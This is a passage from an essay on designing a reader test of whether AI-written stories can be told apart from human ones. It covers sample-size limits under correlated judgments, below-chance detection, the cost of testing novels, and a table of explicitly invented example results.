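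Recruiting more readers would barely help. The abstract of a preprint of the study, *Bot or not*, gives a count of 1,498 readers, who, spread over six stories, would also be equivalent to about 112 independent readings. The difference of 184 readers between the two counts adds less than one independent reading. The number of independent readings cannot exceed the number of works divided by ρ, here 6 / 0.05 = 120, however many people take part.

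This limit applies to conclusions about ChatGPT's stories in general. For conclusions about these six stories alone, all 1,682 readers count.

The *New York Times* quiz gives a rough idea of how large ρ can be. The share of readers who chose Claude's passage varied across the five pairs with a standard deviation of 8 points, which gives a ρ of about 0.026 (0.08² / 0.25). At that ρ, five pairs are worth at most about 190 independent judgments, even with 86,000 readers. A ρ of 0.05 corresponds to a standard deviation of 11 points.

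The table shows what 1,500 judgments are worth when ρ is 0.05.

| Pairs of stories | Judges per pair | Equivalent independent judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150 | 178 |
| 30 | 50 | 435 |
| 50 | 30 | 612 |
| 100 | 15 | 882 |
| 300 | 5 | 1,250 |

This is why the protocol has 100 briefs. With 15 judges for each pair, it narrowly exceeds the required 860. With 43 pairs or fewer, no number of judges would be enough. Reading two stories of 4,500 words takes 36 minutes at 250 words a minute, so each panel needs 900 hours of reading for each comparison group. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid general readers about $15 an hour, and at that rate the reading would cost $13,500.

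A pilot study should estimate ρ first. If ρ is 0.1, the same 1,500 judgments provide only as much information as 625 independent ones, and the test needs nearly 140 pairs. Judgments by the same person are also correlated, because some people are better at spotting machine stories than others. If judges read more than one pair, the analysis has to allow for differences between judges as well as between pairs, as Köbis and Mossink's regressions do.

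### When judges do worse than guessing

A detection score of 40% means that judges noticed a difference between the works but attributed the wrong qualities to the machine. They would have been right 60% of the time if they had reversed every answer. The margin has a lower limit of 45% so that such a score isn't treated as a better result for the machine than 50%.

Porter and Machery's readers identified poems correctly 46.6% of the time, in about 16,000 judgments of 100 poems. If all those judgments were independent, the 90% interval would be about 46% to 47%. Detection would then be reliably below chance but within 5 points of it, so the difference would be real but could still be too small to matter. If judgments of the same poem have a correlation (ρ) of 0.05, the 16,000 judgments are only as informative as about 1,800 independent ones, and the interval widens to 44.7%–48.5%. Detection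 is still below chance, but the data no longer show that it is within 5 points.

Training some of the judges can show whether the others have the wrong idea of machine writing. Half of the detection panel could first read five human stories and five machine stories, all labelled, as Davis's criticism of the poetry study suggests. If the untrained judges score 40% and the trained ones 70%, people can learn to recognise the machine's stories once they know what to look for.

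An average of 50% can also hide large differences between pairs. If judges are right 80% of the time on half of the pairs and 20% of the time on the other half, they average 50% without guessing on any pair. The organisers should therefore publish the score for every pair.

### What would a test of novels cost?

A test might use 60 books of 100,000 words each, half of them written by a model, with 20 readers per book. At 250 words a minute, one reading would take 400 minutes, so the 1,200 readings would take 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. General readers at $15 an hour would cost $120,000. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid expert readers $75 to compare ten pairs of excerpts, about 9,000 words in all. At that rate per word, expert readers for the same test would cost about $1 million.

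Even 1,200 readings would not be enough to show that detection is within 5 points of chance. If ρ is 0.05, they provide only about as much information as 615 independent readings.

Cheaper designs all leave something out.

| Design | Hours of reading | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 60 novels, 20 readers each | 8,000 | – |
| 120 novels, 5 readers each | 4,000 | A clear picture of how far readers disagree about each book |
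| 60 novellas of 20,000 words, 20 readers each | 1,600 | Most of the length over which a novel can become repetitive or contradict itself |
| The last 10,000 words of 60 novels, with a 1,000-word summary of the rest, 20 readers each | 880 | Whether anyone would have read that far, and whether the ending is a surprise |

Using more books and fewer readers is the best trade-off. It halves the reading time but keeps about four-fifths of the information, equivalent to 500 independent readings. Finding 60 human novels that judges won't recognise would be difficult, though unpublished manuscripts would do. The summaries in the last design are a more serious problem, because whoever writes them has to decide which early details to mention. A summary of *Pride and Prejudice* that mentions Wickham's evasiveness gives away the clue, while one that omits it makes Darcy's letter seem to come from nowhere.

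Another way to save time is to compare only endings, since judges can compare several in the time it takes to read one more complete story. In *How Creative is AI writing?*, Asano and Bastos had 58 people with backgrounds in creative writing rank the endings of 25 Japanese stories in four conditions, including collaboration between a person and an AI. But this design can't test whether a model can plant a clue early in a story and use it later, because the model only writes the ending.

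### Reading the results

The following results are invented. A model wrote one story without human help from each of the 100 briefs, and expert readers compared its stories with those of each human group. Except for the detection scores, the percentages show how often judges chose the machine's story. The 90% intervals, in brackets, assume a ρ of 0.05.

| | Against amateurs | Against professionals | Against prize-winners |
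|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (correct) | 51% (48–54) | 42% (39–45) | 63% (60–66) |
| Preference | 61% (58–64) | 52% (49–55) | 31% (28–34) |
| Coherence | 66% (63–69) | 58% (55–61) | 47% (44–50) |
| Storytelling | 57% (54–60) | 44% (41–47) | 28% (26–30) |
| Emotional effect | 56% (53–59) | 50% (47–53) | 30% (27–33) |
| Preference after disclosure | 54% (51–57) | 43% (40–46) | 25% (23–27) |

The model passes on detection against amateurs because the whole interval lies between 45% and 55%. The judges also prefer its stories. A newspaper could accurately report that experts can't tell the model's stories from amateurs' stories and prefer the model's, but not that the model writes as well as people do.

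The results against professionals are harder to interpret. The judges like both sets of stories about equally, but they find the machine's stories more coherent and the professionals' stories better told. Detection is below chance, so the model fools most of the judges but doesn't match the professionals, because judges who couldn't tell the stories apart would score at chance. They may be taking tidy plots as a sign of a human author. After disclosure, the model's share falls by 9 points, although the stories haven't changed.

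The prize-winners clearly win on everything except coherence. On coherence, the interval runs from 44% to 50%, so the test falls just short of showing that the model is within 5 points of them, but it doesn't show a larger gap either. More pairs would settle the question, and would help much more than adding judges for the same 100 pairs.

With 18 results in one table, one or two could mislead by chance. The organisers should therefore name detection and preference as the main results before the test, and retest any surprising score on a single criterion with new stories. They should also report general readers' judgements in a second table, since these readers might well prefer the machine's stories to the professionals'.
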